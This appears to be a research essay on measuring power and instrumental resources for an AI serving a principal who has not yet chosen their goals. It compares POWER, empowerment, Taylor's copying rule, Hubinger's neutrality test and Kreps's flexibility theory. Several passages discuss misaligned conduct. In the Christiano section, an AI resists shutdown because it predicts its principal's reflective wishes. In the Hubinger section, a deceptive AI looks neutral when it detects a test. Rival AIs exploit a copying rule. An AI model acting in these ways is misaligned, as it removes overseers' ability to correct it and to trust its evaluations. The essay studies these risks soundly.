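John Rawls faced almost exactly the undecided principal's problem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what they would want from life. He proposed that they would seek primary goods, "things it is supposed a rational man wants whatever else he wants" (quoted in Sen 1987, *Freedom of Choice*). These include basic liberties, free choice of occupation, the powers of office, income and wealth, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves.

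Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz each objected in 1973 that these goods do not serve every plan of life equally well. Nagel argued that they suit individuals who want the means to carry out their own plans, but are much less useful to someone who believes that a good life is possible only in a society where people work together towards shared ends. Schwartz described a socialist who thinks that people flourish through their work and that wealth beyond a modest level gets in the way of this.

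Rawls had already noted that nobody has to accept more than they want, which answers part of the objection. The socialist can give away a personal fortune, but that will not turn a rich, competitive society into the one they hoped to live in.

In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), Rawls conceded that some ways of life would do better than others under just institutions. People who want a communal life can found communities within a free society, and if a way of life still fails to attract members under fair conditions, Rawls did not think this alone showed injustice. He later also redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who can form and revise a view of the good life, instead of what every rational person wants.

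This defence of neutrality concedes a great deal, since it relies on a particular ideal of a citizen. But it suits an undecided principal better than one might expect. By definition, this principal will form a view of what they want, so goods that help them do so, such as education, time, honest information and freedom from pressure, serve a purpose they already have. The argument does not extend to the rest of their lives, because they may decide on a goal for which more wealth or a wider choice of occupations is useless. An AI that gave up other things to secure these would then have chosen badly for them.

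Sen raised a different difficulty, that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A bicycle doesn't give the freedom to move about to someone whose disability prevents them from riding it. Somebody with a larger body or a faster metabolism needs more food, and so more income, to be equally well nourished. A country can also have much more income per head than another but offer its people less freedom to live a long life. In 1984 South Africa's national income per head was $2,340 and its life expectancy was 54. In China income per head was $310 and life expectancy was 69, and in Sri Lanka the figures were $360 and 70. If an AI had to place an undecided principal in an average position in one of these countries, it would choose South Africa if it went by income, but China or Sri Lanka if it went by life expectancy.

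Sen would measure what people are able to do and be. Combining these abilities into a single total requires weights for health, movement, learning and any other abilities counted, and Sen calls the choice of weights "inescapably evaluational". Rawls's list of primary goods also needs weights when one position offers more liberty and another more income.

### The weighted sum

A theorem about social choice that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 makes clear the structure these disputes share. The theorem concerns a society of individuals, but one can replace the individuals with possible goals.

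Suppose a measure M gives every position a score, and also scores gambles, such as a coin toss that decides which of two holdings the principal receives. Two conditions seem reasonable. The measure should treat gambles as expected-utility theory does, so that the score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its results, weighted by their probabilities. It should also respect unanimity among goals: if two prospects are equally good for every goal, they tie, and if one dominates the other, it scores higher. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that

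M(x) = w₁V(x, R₁) + w₂V(x, R₂) + … + a constant

where V(x, R₁) is the optimal value of position x under the first goal and w₁, w₂ and so on are positive weights.

Each position can be described by a list of how good it is for each goal, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for holding A and (1, 1, 0, 0) for holding B. By unanimity, two prospects with the same list have the same score, so the score depends only on the list. A coin toss between two positions has a list halfway between theirs, and by the first condition its score is also halfway between theirs. If the score averages this way for every gamble, it must rise by a fixed amount for each unit of value to a given goal, and that amount is the goal's weight. Unanimity ensures that the weights can be positive.

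Each pair of weights sets an exchange rate. If w₁ is twice w₃, a one-point gain for goal 1 offsets a two-point loss for goal 3. In the three-holdings example, A and B tie under equal weights, as they did for POWER.

Ranking A and B as tied is a definite judgement that they are equal in value, whereas dominance leaves them unranked. Suppose the AI could improve A so that it gives a 51% chance at each goal. If A and B had been equal, the improved A would have to be better than B. But dominance still does not rank the improved A against B, because a principal who adopts goal 1 does better with B than with either version of A.

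Critics of Harsanyi's original theorem object that a sum of welfare ignores how fairly a society distributes it. This objection has less force here, because only one of the goals will turn out to be the principal's and the others are not people who can be wronged. The conditions are therefore, if anything, easier to accept for goals than for citizens.

Measures that are not weighted sums must break one of the conditions. Empowerment breaks unanimity by ranking C above A. Heitzig and Potham's individual power respects unanimity but breaks the condition on gambles. With ζ = 2, and leaving all other goals aside, a principal who is sure of attaining goal 1 has 0 bits, and so does one who is sure of attaining goal 2. If a coin toss will decide which of these positions the principal gets, the sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.25, and their power before the toss is −1 bit, lower than after either result.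 Heitzig and Potham intended the measure to penalize unreliability. The theorem does not apply to it, but it still weights goals, because it gives every goal on its list one term in the sum.

Complete markets are the exception, because more money then serves every goal better and every set of positive weights gives the same ranking. When some markets are missing, different goals again give different rankings, and an AI that keeps maximizing market value is using prices as its weights.

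### Equal weights

Making all the weights equal is the obvious way to be fair, but the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as with the earlier list of forests and cities. Equal weighting applies the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them the same probability.

The table scores the three-holdings example in four ways, each giving every listed goal the same weight. The second column lists goal 3 as two separate goals, and the third does the same with goal 1. The chances of success do not change.

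| What the AI does | Four goals | Goal 3 split in two | Goal 1 split in two | Four goals, rescaled to the available holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Acquires B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Whether B wins, ties or loses against A depends on how the list of goals is written. Dividing goals as finely as possible would not settle the matter, since any goal can be divided further. Dividing them according to how many people hold them may well be sensible, but it relies on evidence about what people want, and the principle of indifference was supposed to work without such evidence.

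The other columns measure each goal by its chance of success. The last column keeps the same four goals but gives 0 to the worst available result for each goal and 1 to the best, so that every goal counts equally. For goal 3, the best available result is A's 50%, so A scores 1 and doing nothing, at 40%, scores 0.8. For goal 1, the best is B's 100%, so A scores only 0.5. A and doing nothing now both beat B.

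Both scales treat all goals alike, and the rescaled one has the advantage that a goal does not lose influence merely because the AI can do little for it. But the rescaled ranking also depends on which other holdings are available. If the AI could acquire a fourth holding that guaranteed only goals 3 and 4, the best result for every goal would be 100%, and A and B would tie again, even if the AI did not intend to acquire that holding.

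It is harder to choose a scale for goals that people can attain by degrees, because these goals have no natural maximum. Suppose one person wants as many happy lives as possible and another wants a quiet valley. If 1 stands for the best result physically possible, nothing an AI does on Earth this century will move the first goal noticeably above 0, while buying one piece of land could move the second from 0 to 1. An AI that weights the two goals equally on that scale would almost always buy the valley. If 1 stands for the best result achievable this century, the first goal has far more influence on what the AI does.

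### Ranking options by power when the goal is unknown

Philosophers have recently examined what one can predict about an agent's choices without knowing its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers whether an agent with randomly drawn desires would tend to seek resources and power, as Bostrom suggested.

Gallow assumes that every possible outcome is equally likely to satisfy the agent, that its desire for an outcome is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and that its desires for different outcomes are independent.

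Under these assumptions, in any single decision between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second, however much money or energy one of them would bring. This is because every possible set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, which falls below the average by as much as the original rises above it and so reverses every preference between two acts.

Gallow finds three exceptions. One is a mild bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results averages many desires, so the act is seldom the best or the worst choice. In an example with three acts, the agent chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. Another is that, in many simple decisions, the agent is biased towards keeping its present desires.

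The third bias, and the one closest to POWER, is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take one prize now or wait and choose among four others. If its desires for all five are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five. But having more choices is different from having more resources, or even from staying alive. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent with randomly drawn desires would tend to play. A measure that rewarded an AI for the number of decisions its principal might go on to make would have the same flaw.

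Gallow also separates the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it, and Thorstad draws a similar distinction. Being a billionaire might help with most people's plans, but most people sensibly don't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. One might reply that a very capable AI could get the money at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something a person doesn't want, so calling a plan low-cost already assumes something about their desires. If making a fortune meant 20 years without privacy for the AI's principal, some possible principals would hardly mind and others would find it terrible.

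To formalize the idea that power is useful for most goals, Tarsney compares the gambles an agent could bring about from different positions. If one position allows every gamble that another allows, and also extends the range in every direction, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will prefer it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect. Survival usually widens the range too, since a dead agent can bring about only one gamble, and free information never narrows it, since the agent can ignore what it learns. These are all cases of dominance, and the sceptics' arguments against neutral resources do not refute them.

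Tarsney then asks whether a ranking could cover every pair of positions and still predict which ones agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. The distribution of goals need only treat all outcomes alike, exclude no range of possible goals, and leave out agents that are indifferent to everything. The proof that no such ranking exists uses two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely. In the second, the agent raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6.

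| What the agent can do | Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | Independent uniform values | Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out one outcome | 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please mostly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it prefers the first position. An agent that is hard to please wants the best chance at the one good outcome, so it prefers the second. The two positions tie in the middle column, which uses the distribution that Turner and colleagues often use for POWER. The outer columns are extreme cases that Tarsney's conditions exclude, but the conditions allow distributions very close to them, which produce the same two rankings.

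This goes further than the objection that a list of goals may contain too many of one kind. All three columns treat the four outcomes alike, yet the ranking still reverses. To choose between the positions, an AI would have to know whether its principal is likely to be content with most futures or with very few. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles, without information about where the agents' goals come from, must either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict what the agents will choose.

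### How much the weights matter

None of these results shows that all weights are equally reasonable. An AI working for a human can reject many sets of weights because it knows a good deal about what humans come to want. The results also matter more for close calls than for lopsided ones. Suppose holding A instead gave a 99% chance at each of the four goals. B would still be better for a principal who adopts goal 1 or goal 2, so neither holding would dominate the other. But B would outscore A only if goals 1 and 2 carried more than 99% of the total weight. Someone who weighted every listed goal equally would reach that figure only by splitting goals 1 and 2 into more than 198 variations in total while leaving goals 3 and 4 whole. For a choice like this, every set of weights that anyone finds plausible gives the same answer.

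Tarsney makes a similar point about absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power for any goal, and a position very close to it is nearly as attractive. If we know that power is useful for most goals, we may therefore be able to predict a good deal about an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, but much less about one in a crowded world where nobody can hope for it and seeking power is risky.

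For a principal, the argument depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome includes how it came about, a principal whose AI has seized power can no longer achieve "a just society that nobody seized power to create". Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if one distinguishes outcomes finely enough. Gallow thinks real-world decisions call for such fine distinctions, since an agent may care about what it does as well as what results.

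Small differences in weight can also have large effects when the options are close. A capable AI will often face close options because it will already have discarded those that are worse for every goal. Suppose an AI has 100 units to divide between preparing for goal 1 and preparing for goal 3, with weights of 51% and 49%. If each unit does as much good as the last, the weighted sum is highest when goal 1 gets all 100 units, so a bias of two percentage points leaves goal 3 with nothing. If the benefit to each goal grows only with the square root of the units spent on it, the best division is about 52 to 48, and the bias hardly matters. The goal of as many happy lives as possible is closer to the first case, and the quiet valley is closer to the second.

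## Proposals that avoid a single neutral total

Researchers have proposed several ways for an AI to act before its principal has decided on the weights, without settling them on its own. It could copy how other people divide their resources, check that its methods help every goal equally, infer weights from the principal's own choices, or try to work out what the principal would, after careful thought, want it to gather. None of these needs a measure that ranks every position without favouring anybody's goals.

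### Copying what rivals buy

In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Jessica Taylor, who proved the theorem about coalitions behind the strategy-stealing argument, assumes that power has several dimensions and that some kinds of power are more useful for some values than for others. Tarsney's proof supports this assumption by showing that no ranking of options by power can both compare every pair and predict choices.

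In Taylor's example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, but nobody knows which. People disagree, and no argument will bring them to agree because they started from different assumptions. Those who expect a green sun buy solar panels that absorb green light, and the others buy panels that absorb blue light. Somebody who owns only green panels will be rich if the sun turns green and poor if it turns blue, so Taylor thinks describing their power takes at least two numbers, one for each future.

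An AI buying panels for a user who expects a green sun should buy green panels. If the user has no opinion, Taylor suggests that the AI copy the overall mix. If 60% of the panels that everyone buys absorb green light, the AI should spend 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. For example, if other people own 594 green panels and 396 blue ones, and the user can afford ten, the AI should buy six green and four blue.

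| What the AI buys | User's share of energy if the sun turns green | User's share if it turns blue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 green, 4 blue | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 5 green, 5 blue | 0.83% | 1.25% |
| 10 green | 1.66% | 0% |
| 10 blue | 0% | 2.46% |

An even split looks like the fair choice for somebody with no opinion, but it costs the user part of their share if the sun turns green. Copying the mix keeps the share at 1% in both futures, and the same method works for any number of futures. If the user spends w out of the W that everyone spends, and a fraction f of all spending goes on things that are useful in a certain future, the user's share of those things is

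(w × f) / (W × f) = w / W

The fraction f cancels out, so the share is the same whichever future occurs, and the AI doesn't need to estimate how likely a green sun is. Similarly, an index fund that holds every company in proportion to its market value keeps its owner's share of the stock market constant without predicting which companies will do well.

Taylor extends the idea to discount rates, which are somewhat like beliefs about which times matter, and to preferences about which parts of the universe to settle. In the general version, designers estimate what kinds of power a "benchmark" unaligned AI would seek, then build an aligned AI that gains the same kinds for its user. Taylor grants that a user with definite beliefs could do better, but argues that a user without them ends up no worse off than before.

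That is true of the user's share but not necessarily of what they can do with it. In the first row of the table, the user has six working panels if the sun turns green and four if it turns blue. A user who needs five to heat their house can do so only under a green sun, although their share is the same either way.

The rule also copies the benchmark's purchases, whatever the reasons for them. If rivals spend 90% of their money on the next decade because they are impatient, the AI will do the same, and a principal who takes thirty years to decide will have their usual 1% of the little that remains. If nobody buys panels for a red sun, the AI won't either, although one red panel would give its owner all the energy in that future. And if most buyers follow Taylor's rule, the 60% figure will reflect the opinions of the few who don't.

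In the three-holdings example, suppose that 50% of rivals' spending goes on holdings like A, 40% on holdings like B and 10% on holdings like C. An AI that can acquire only one holding cannot copy this mix exactly, but it can choose one at random with the same probabilities. If the principal then adopts goal 1 or goal 2, they have a 65% chance of attaining it. If they adopt goal 3 or goal 4, the chance is 25%. Choosing only between A and B, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, would raise these chances to 70% and 30%. The first lottery is worse for every goal because it reflects some rivals' taste for C's patterns, which this principal doesn't share.

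A rival that knows about the rule can exploit it. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai imagines an AI that looks for a statement that the user's AI cannot ask its user about and that, if true, would mean the rival wins a future war. The rival adopts a strong belief in it, waits for the user's AI to copy the belief, and then offers a settlement. Suppose the statement is that an untested weapon works, and the rival would win 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A user's AI that thinks the weapon has a 20% chance of working expects to lose 26% of the time. If it copies a rival that claims to be 90% sure, it expects to lose 82% of the time and will accept a settlement that reflects those odds.

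Taylor replied that the AI should match its rival as the rival was before it started hiding or changing its beliefs. Dai answered that the rival could pretend to have held the strange belief all along. Taylor then suggested that designers might trace the belief back to whatever process produced the rival, but called this idea sketchy and was unsure what to do when power keeps shifting between AIs. So copying works best when the benchmark is easy to observe and doesn't know that anyone is copying it. Panel sales come close to meeting these conditions, but a capable adversary does not.

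### Checking that every goal gains equally

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger takes up the equal-benefit test in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). He wants to separate an AI into an objective and the procedure that optimizes for it. An overseer would then check that the objective is acceptable and that the procedure works equally well for any objective somebody might give it. An overseer who trusted the procedure would not have to evaluate each of the AI's plans. This would help because some plans that an AI needs to stay competitive may be very hard to justify to a human.

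Hubinger's condition starts from some division of resources among a set of goals. If everybody gets access to the procedure, the division should stay as it was. He measures departures from this condition with

spread(f) = the standard deviation, over the goals R, of [V(f(R), R) − V(nothing, R)]

where f(R) is the plan that procedure f produces for goal R, and V is how well a plan serves the goal. The standard deviation is a measure of how far numbers typically lie from their average, so a spread of 0 means that every goal gains by the same amount. Attainable utility preservation uses nearly the same ingredients, but it averages the sizes of the changes, while Hubinger looks at how much they differ. His first version also ignored whether a change was a gain or a loss. Turner pointed out that this was a mistake, since helping one goal and harming another by the same amount would have counted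 as neutral.

For the three holdings, the spread of the gains over doing nothing is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The test ranks A above B, although they have the same average chance of success, but it scores A and C equally because C sets every goal back by the same amount. A designer would have to combine the spread with some measure of how large the gains are, which brings back the question of how much average gain is worth giving up for equality. For example, if A offered only a 41% chance at each goal, its spread would still be 0, but its average gain would be a tenth of B's.

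Those figures are for an AI that acquires the same holding whatever its principal wants. Hubinger's test is about procedures that are given the goal, so suppose instead that the principal names a goal and the AI acquires the best holding for it. The AI gets B for goals 1 and 2, a gain of 0.6, and A for goals 3 and 4, a gain of 0.1. No other choice among these holdings would serve any of the four goals better, yet the spread is 0.25. The AI could reduce the spread to 0 by acquiring A for every goal, but that would help nobody and would halve the chance of success for people with goal 1 or goal 2.

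A reader of Hubinger's post raised the same difficulty with a more extreme case. Effort can advance some goals, such as increasing the number of paperclips in the world, but not others, such as increasing the number of perpetual motion machines. Any capable procedure will help the first kind much more than the second, so the spread will be large even for a procedure that most people would call neutral. The reader thought rescaling the goals might help but didn't know how to do it. Another commenter doubted that neutral optimization makes sense apart from the AI's environment.

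Turner added an example of how the test treats irreversible choices. In a maze, half the destinations lie behind a one-way door on the left and half behind one on the right. Any plan that goes through a door helps half the goals and rules out the rest, so the test flags all such plans. For an undecided principal, waiting at the fork is sensible while it has no downside. But if both doors lock at noon, an AI that waits until then has lost every destination, and its spread is 0.

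### Counting bits of optimization

In 2020 Hubinger proposed a second version that does not depend on how far each goal can advance. It builds on a definition by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which asks how rarely a random choice would do as well as the AI's. If p is a probability distribution over the actions available, the optimization power in an action a is

opt(a, R) = −log₂ (the probability that an action drawn from p serves R at least as well as a)

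An action has 10 bits if only one random choice in 1,024 would do as well. Hubinger scores a whole AI by comparing it with a system that picks at random from the best fraction q of actions. If the AI does as well as a random pick from the best eighth, it has 3 bits. He then asks whether the number of bits varies much from goal to goal. Since the score depends only on how an action ranks among the alternatives, hard and easy goals are scored on the same scale.

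Hubinger's example is an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, and also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. If the AI has 10 bits for profits but only 3 for the state of the world, Pichai may give it a great deal of influence to increase profits, or competitors may force him to, and his other values will lose out over time even though the AI remains obedient. Hubinger thinks current training methods produce this kind of imbalance because they work better for values that are easy to measure.

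This example is about one AI serving one person's several values, whereas Christiano's discussion of strategy-stealing is about many agents competing in the same world. Hubinger acknowledged that he had switched between the two ideas, but argued that they are nearly equivalent if most advanced AIs are copies of a few systems. The single-AI case is the relevant one for an undecided principal, since one AI will have to serve whichever goal the principal adopts.

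The table applies Yudkowsky's definition to the three holdings and counts the AI's four choices, including doing nothing, as equally likely.

| What the AI does | Bits for goals 1 and 2 | Bits for goals 3 and 4 | Spread of bits | Spread of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Acquires B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Acquires C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0.42 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
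| Acquires the best holding for each goal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The new version correctly passes an AI that does the best it can for each goal. But it no longer treats A as neutral, because an even chance is the best possible result for goal 3 and only the second best for goal 1. C still gets a perfect score despite having no bits for any goal, so a low spread is again a good sign only if the bits are high.

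The number of bits depends on which actions go into p. If C came in ten nearly identical versions, the list would have 13 entries instead of four, and B's spread would rise from 1 to 1.85, though B does the same thing. Hubinger suggests a p that gives simpler policies more weight, which reduces the effect of adding minor variants. One reader pointed out that if someone in a very simple universe wrote a policy down in a prominent place, the policy would count as simple even if it ran to trillions of pages, because "whatever is written there" is a short description.

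Another comment pointed out that the length of a goal's description can affect the measure. Suppose two programs search for plans in exactly the same way, but one contains a 20-bit description of its goal and the other a 500-bit description. If p favours short programs, the second can look as if it applies up to 480 more bits of optimization than the first. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this. The correction is right for comparing search procedures, but less obviously right for a principal with complicated values, because the need to write a long description correctly is one of the things that puts such values at a disadvantage.

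Dai noted that Hubinger meant his 2019 formula as a starting point for others. Hubinger's list of remaining work includes removing the need for a set of goals that contains everything people care about, and the need to calculate how a plan will perform in situations that nobody can yet sample. Another reader warned that a deceptive AI might make itself look neutral whenever it detects a test. Hubinger answered that the measure applies to the algorithm inside the AI, not its answers, but accepted that an AI that plans ahead could still do this.

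### Learning the weights from the principal's choices

The equal-benefit test is neutral among the goals on a list, but an undecided principal might not want neutrality. They probably have some idea of what they may come to want, even if they can't state it. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps showed how to find this out without asking about goals.

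Kreps considers a person who chooses now among sets of options and will later pick one option from the chosen set. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini illustrate this in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* with someone choosing a menu today for a dinner several months away. If the diner knew what they would want that night, they would judge each menu by its best dish, so a menu with both fish and curry would be only as good as the better of the two dishes alone. If the diner prefers the longer menu to each of the shorter ones, they must be unsure what they will feel like eating.

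Kreps's theorem turns this remark into a formula. It requires that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains, and that a dish which adds nothing to a menu also adds nothing after the menu grows. Anyone whose ranking of menus meets these conditions chooses as if they were maximizing

V(menu) = the sum, over possible future tastes s, of the value under s of the best dish on the menu

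Kreps derives the tastes as part of his conclusion, without assuming that anyone has a list of them. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the diner really foresees the tastes or only behaves as if they did.

A principal could therefore give an AI comparisons between collections of holdings instead of naming goals. If the principal says that adding C to any collection is worth nothing, the AI can conclude that the principal doesn't expect to want the 16 patterns, so it no longer matters whether they count as one outcome or 16. If the principal prefers a choice between A and B to either one alone, the AI learns that the principal expects to care about goals in both halves of the list. The formula also gives the value of delaying a choice. With four equally likely goals, A and B are worth 0.5 each, but being able to choose between them once the goal is known is worth 0.75, since the principal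 will take B for goals 1 and 2 and A for the others. An AI that could buy an option on both should be willing to pay a good deal for it.

The result is a weighted sum, as expected from Harsanyi's theorem, but the weights come from the principal and don't have to be fair to anyone else's goals. This is its main advantage over POWER, which needs a distribution from another source.

The choices may not reveal the weights, or even the tastes. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who chooses among menus made from three options and always prefers a longer menu. Two quite different sets of tastes would explain this, as the following values show.

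| | Soup | Fish | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation: taste 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First explanation: taste 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First explanation: taste 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second explanation: taste 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second explanation: taste 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second explanation: taste 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first explanation, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3. Under the second, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both explanations rank the menus the same way, but under the first the diner will care about a single dish and be indifferent between the others, while under the second they will always have a second choice. The difference matters to an AI that may be able to supply only second choices.

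Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include gambles. For example, a menu might offer soup and a coin toss between fish and curry. Adding a coin toss between soup and fish would not improve this menu under the first explanation, but it would under the second, because a diner who likes fish best and soup second would choose the new gamble over soup or the old one. They prove that a person's rankings of such menus essentially determine the possible tastes, as long as the person will handle gambles in the standard way once their tastes are settled. The method requires the principal to answer careful questions about gambles, which most people find hard.

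Even then, an AI may not be able to separate how likely a taste is from how strongly the principal would feel it. A one-in-ten chance of wanting something with strength 10 adds as much to the sum as a one-in-two chance of wanting it with strength 2. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that earlier versions of the theory cannot distinguish these cases. The difference doesn't affect which holding to choose today, since only the product counts. But if news makes the principal certain to want the thing, its weight should rise tenfold in the first case and only double in the second. To separate the cases, Sadowski proposes looking at how a person's rankings of menus change with information.

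Ahn and Sarver find that both probabilities and strengths can be identified if one also observes what the person later picks from the menu. An AI could use this for a principal who makes the same kind of decision many times, such as what to eat or where to travel. It is much less useful when the principal will choose a direction for their life once, because the AI would observe that choice only after acquiring the holding.

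Ahn and Sarver also describe a person who completely overlooks some of the tastes they will turn out to have. For an undecided principal, this is the most serious weakness of the approach. Suppose the principal expects to want goal 1 or goal 2 and has never thought about goals 3 and 4. They will say that A adds nothing to B, so the AI will acquire B, and the principal will have no chance of attaining goal 3 if they come to want it. A measure that spread its weight over more goals would have protected them from this oversight.

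Kreps's assumption that more options never hurt also excludes some reasonable people. Dekel and colleagues mention a person who fears temptation, one who gains from being unable to back down in a negotiation, and one who finds long menus hard to think about. Their theory drops the assumption and lets some possible tastes count against a menu. A recovering gambler who wants an AI to keep casinos out of reach prefers a smaller menu in this way. Under both empowerment and POWER, granting the request would count as a loss of options or, at best, make no difference.

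### Asking what the principal would want on reflection

Because a principal's present choices reflect their present ignorance, Christiano would have the AI act on what the principal would prefer after thinking it through with good information. He means short-term preferences, such as wanting to stay in control, be well informed and gain influence. The principal doesn't have to know how to achieve these, or even be able to tell whether they are in control, because the deployed AI copies a smarter AI and draws on that AI's valuations.

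In the comments on Christiano's essay, several readers had trouble with the idea of short-term preferences on reflection. A commenter called riceissa listed six senses in which a preference might be "short" or "long". The researcher Abram Demski asked whether an AI that served such preferences would feed people candy and junk food, since on reflection people like the taste and avoid these foods only because of their later effects. Christiano answered that he meant preferences about what happens soon, ranked partly by their later consequences. The AI would know that the user wants to be healthy next year, but it wouldn't try to work out the user's ideal life and steer towards it. Christiano thinks it is much worse to estimate a person's values and optimize for them than to do what the person wants.

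Dai thought this concealed a conflict. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, for instance by not resisting when its creators try to switch it off or change its goals. Suppose a principal tries to switch off their AI because it seems to be buying too much land. If the AI predicts that the principal would, on reflection, want the purchases to continue, it has a reason to keep running. It would then be trying to serve the principal's reflective preferences, but the principal couldn't control it, even if its prediction were wrong. If it obeys, it may be going along with a mistake, and rivals that don't defer in this way will gain on it. Dai suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe, and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

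Christiano replied that people's reflective preferences usually include a preference for being able to correct their AI. An AI that understood this, and could follow his argument with Dai, would resist correction only when doing so was right on average. He added that it may be wise to require obedience in every case, even if the user wouldn't want that on reflection, because the AI's judgement could be faulty. Dai answered that the AI would also have to learn how to extend a person's thinking correctly, and to start from the right person. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said that an AI that isn't trying is the main way the plan is likely to fail.

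That last concession makes the method hard to use in place of a measure. Anyone can check a calculation of money or POWER, even if the measure itself is wrong, but nobody can check a prediction about what an undecided person would conclude after years of thought, and there may be no single answer. Christiano allows that any particular process of reflection could go wrong, for example by making a generous person selfish. He still thinks an idealized process of reflection is the best available way to capture what a person really wants, because any better idea could become part of the process.

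In the three-holdings example, reflection rules out C immediately, because anyone who understood the table and expected to adopt one of the four goals would reject it. To choose between A and B, the AI would have to predict how the principal would weigh certainty on two goals against an even chance at all four. Some people would settle on an answer after enough thought, but for others it might depend on which goal they thought about first.

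Dai's other objection is that an aligned AI has no final goal to plan from. An unaligned AI that wants paperclips can work backwards from paperclips to the factories, allies and technology it needs, but an aligned AI can't simply do the same. Christiano said he imagined the aligned AI searching for plans with a rival's methods and access to the same facts, but aiming at flexible influence, rather than watching the rival and imitating it. This reply assumes that good plans for a particular goal can be turned into equally good plans for influence. The strategy-stealing assumption asserts the same thing, so at this point the argument relies on the assumption instead of supporting it.

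A later essay, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, suggests that planning without a final goal is less strange than Dai makes it sound. A chef baking a cake in a restaurant knows that the other chefs will need clean plates, counter space and money, whatever they are cooking, so the chef avoids using these up and wipes down a counter when it is easy to do so. An AI could treat its principal's future selves as the other chefs. But the chef can expect clean plates to be useful because the chef knows the building is a restaurant. An AI with an undecided principal has to guess how much of what exists now the principal will want to keep.

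Christiano also argued that if a user expects other agents' resources to prove more useful than the ones their own AI is gathering, the user should expect the AI to do better by copying the others. This leads back to Taylor's rule and its dependence on the benchmark's tastes. Dai replied that someone who knows this in general may still not know how to match a rival. In a chess game against a superhuman AI, for example, a human player may see that the opponent is getting better positions and still be unable to match them without handing every move to an AI that plays directly to win. An undecided principal lacks even that option, because they have no goal like checkmate to give the AI.

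## How far the measures agree with one another

If every reasonable measure ranked an AI's options the same way, it would hardly matter that none of them is perfectly neutral, and the AI could use whichever was easiest to calculate. The table shows the scores so far for the three holdings. Individual power is calculated with ζ = 2, and the market values are based on the invented prices from the discussion of money.

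| Measure | A | B | C | Doing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | B |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | C |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.62 | C |
| POWER, four goals equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | A or B |
| Attainable utility, average change | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | A or B |
| Individual power, four goals only (bits) | 0 | 1 | −∞ | −0.64 | B |
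| Individual power, 16 patterns as separate goals (bits) | 0.32 | 1 | 4 | 0 | C |
| Individual power, 16 patterns as one goal (bits) | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Equal weights, rescaled to the available holdings | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | A |
| Spread of gains (lower is more equal) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A, C or nothing |

C comes first in three rows and last or joint last in all the others except the spread. The three rows that put it first count its 16 patterns as 16 different things somebody might want, and that choice matters more than the formula. Empowerment, POWER and individual power have quite different formulas, yet all three rank C first and doing nothing last when the patterns count separately. Merging the patterns into one goal moves C from the top of the individual-power ranking to the bottom.

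Individual power favours B over A because it rewards reliability, while rescaled weights favour A. Apart from the spread, which ignores whether goals gain or lose, the rows agree only that A is better than doing nothing.

### Where the measures must agree

Some of the agreement follows from how the measures are defined. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares positions by the set of futures a person could bring about from each. If one set contains another, the person with the larger set can do at least as well, whatever their goals. POWER and empowerment are two ways of turning such a set into a number, and neither falls when the set grows. Oberman concludes that measures of this kind can conflict only when neither set contains the other. For example, someone rich but housebound and someone poor but mobile can each do things the other can't.

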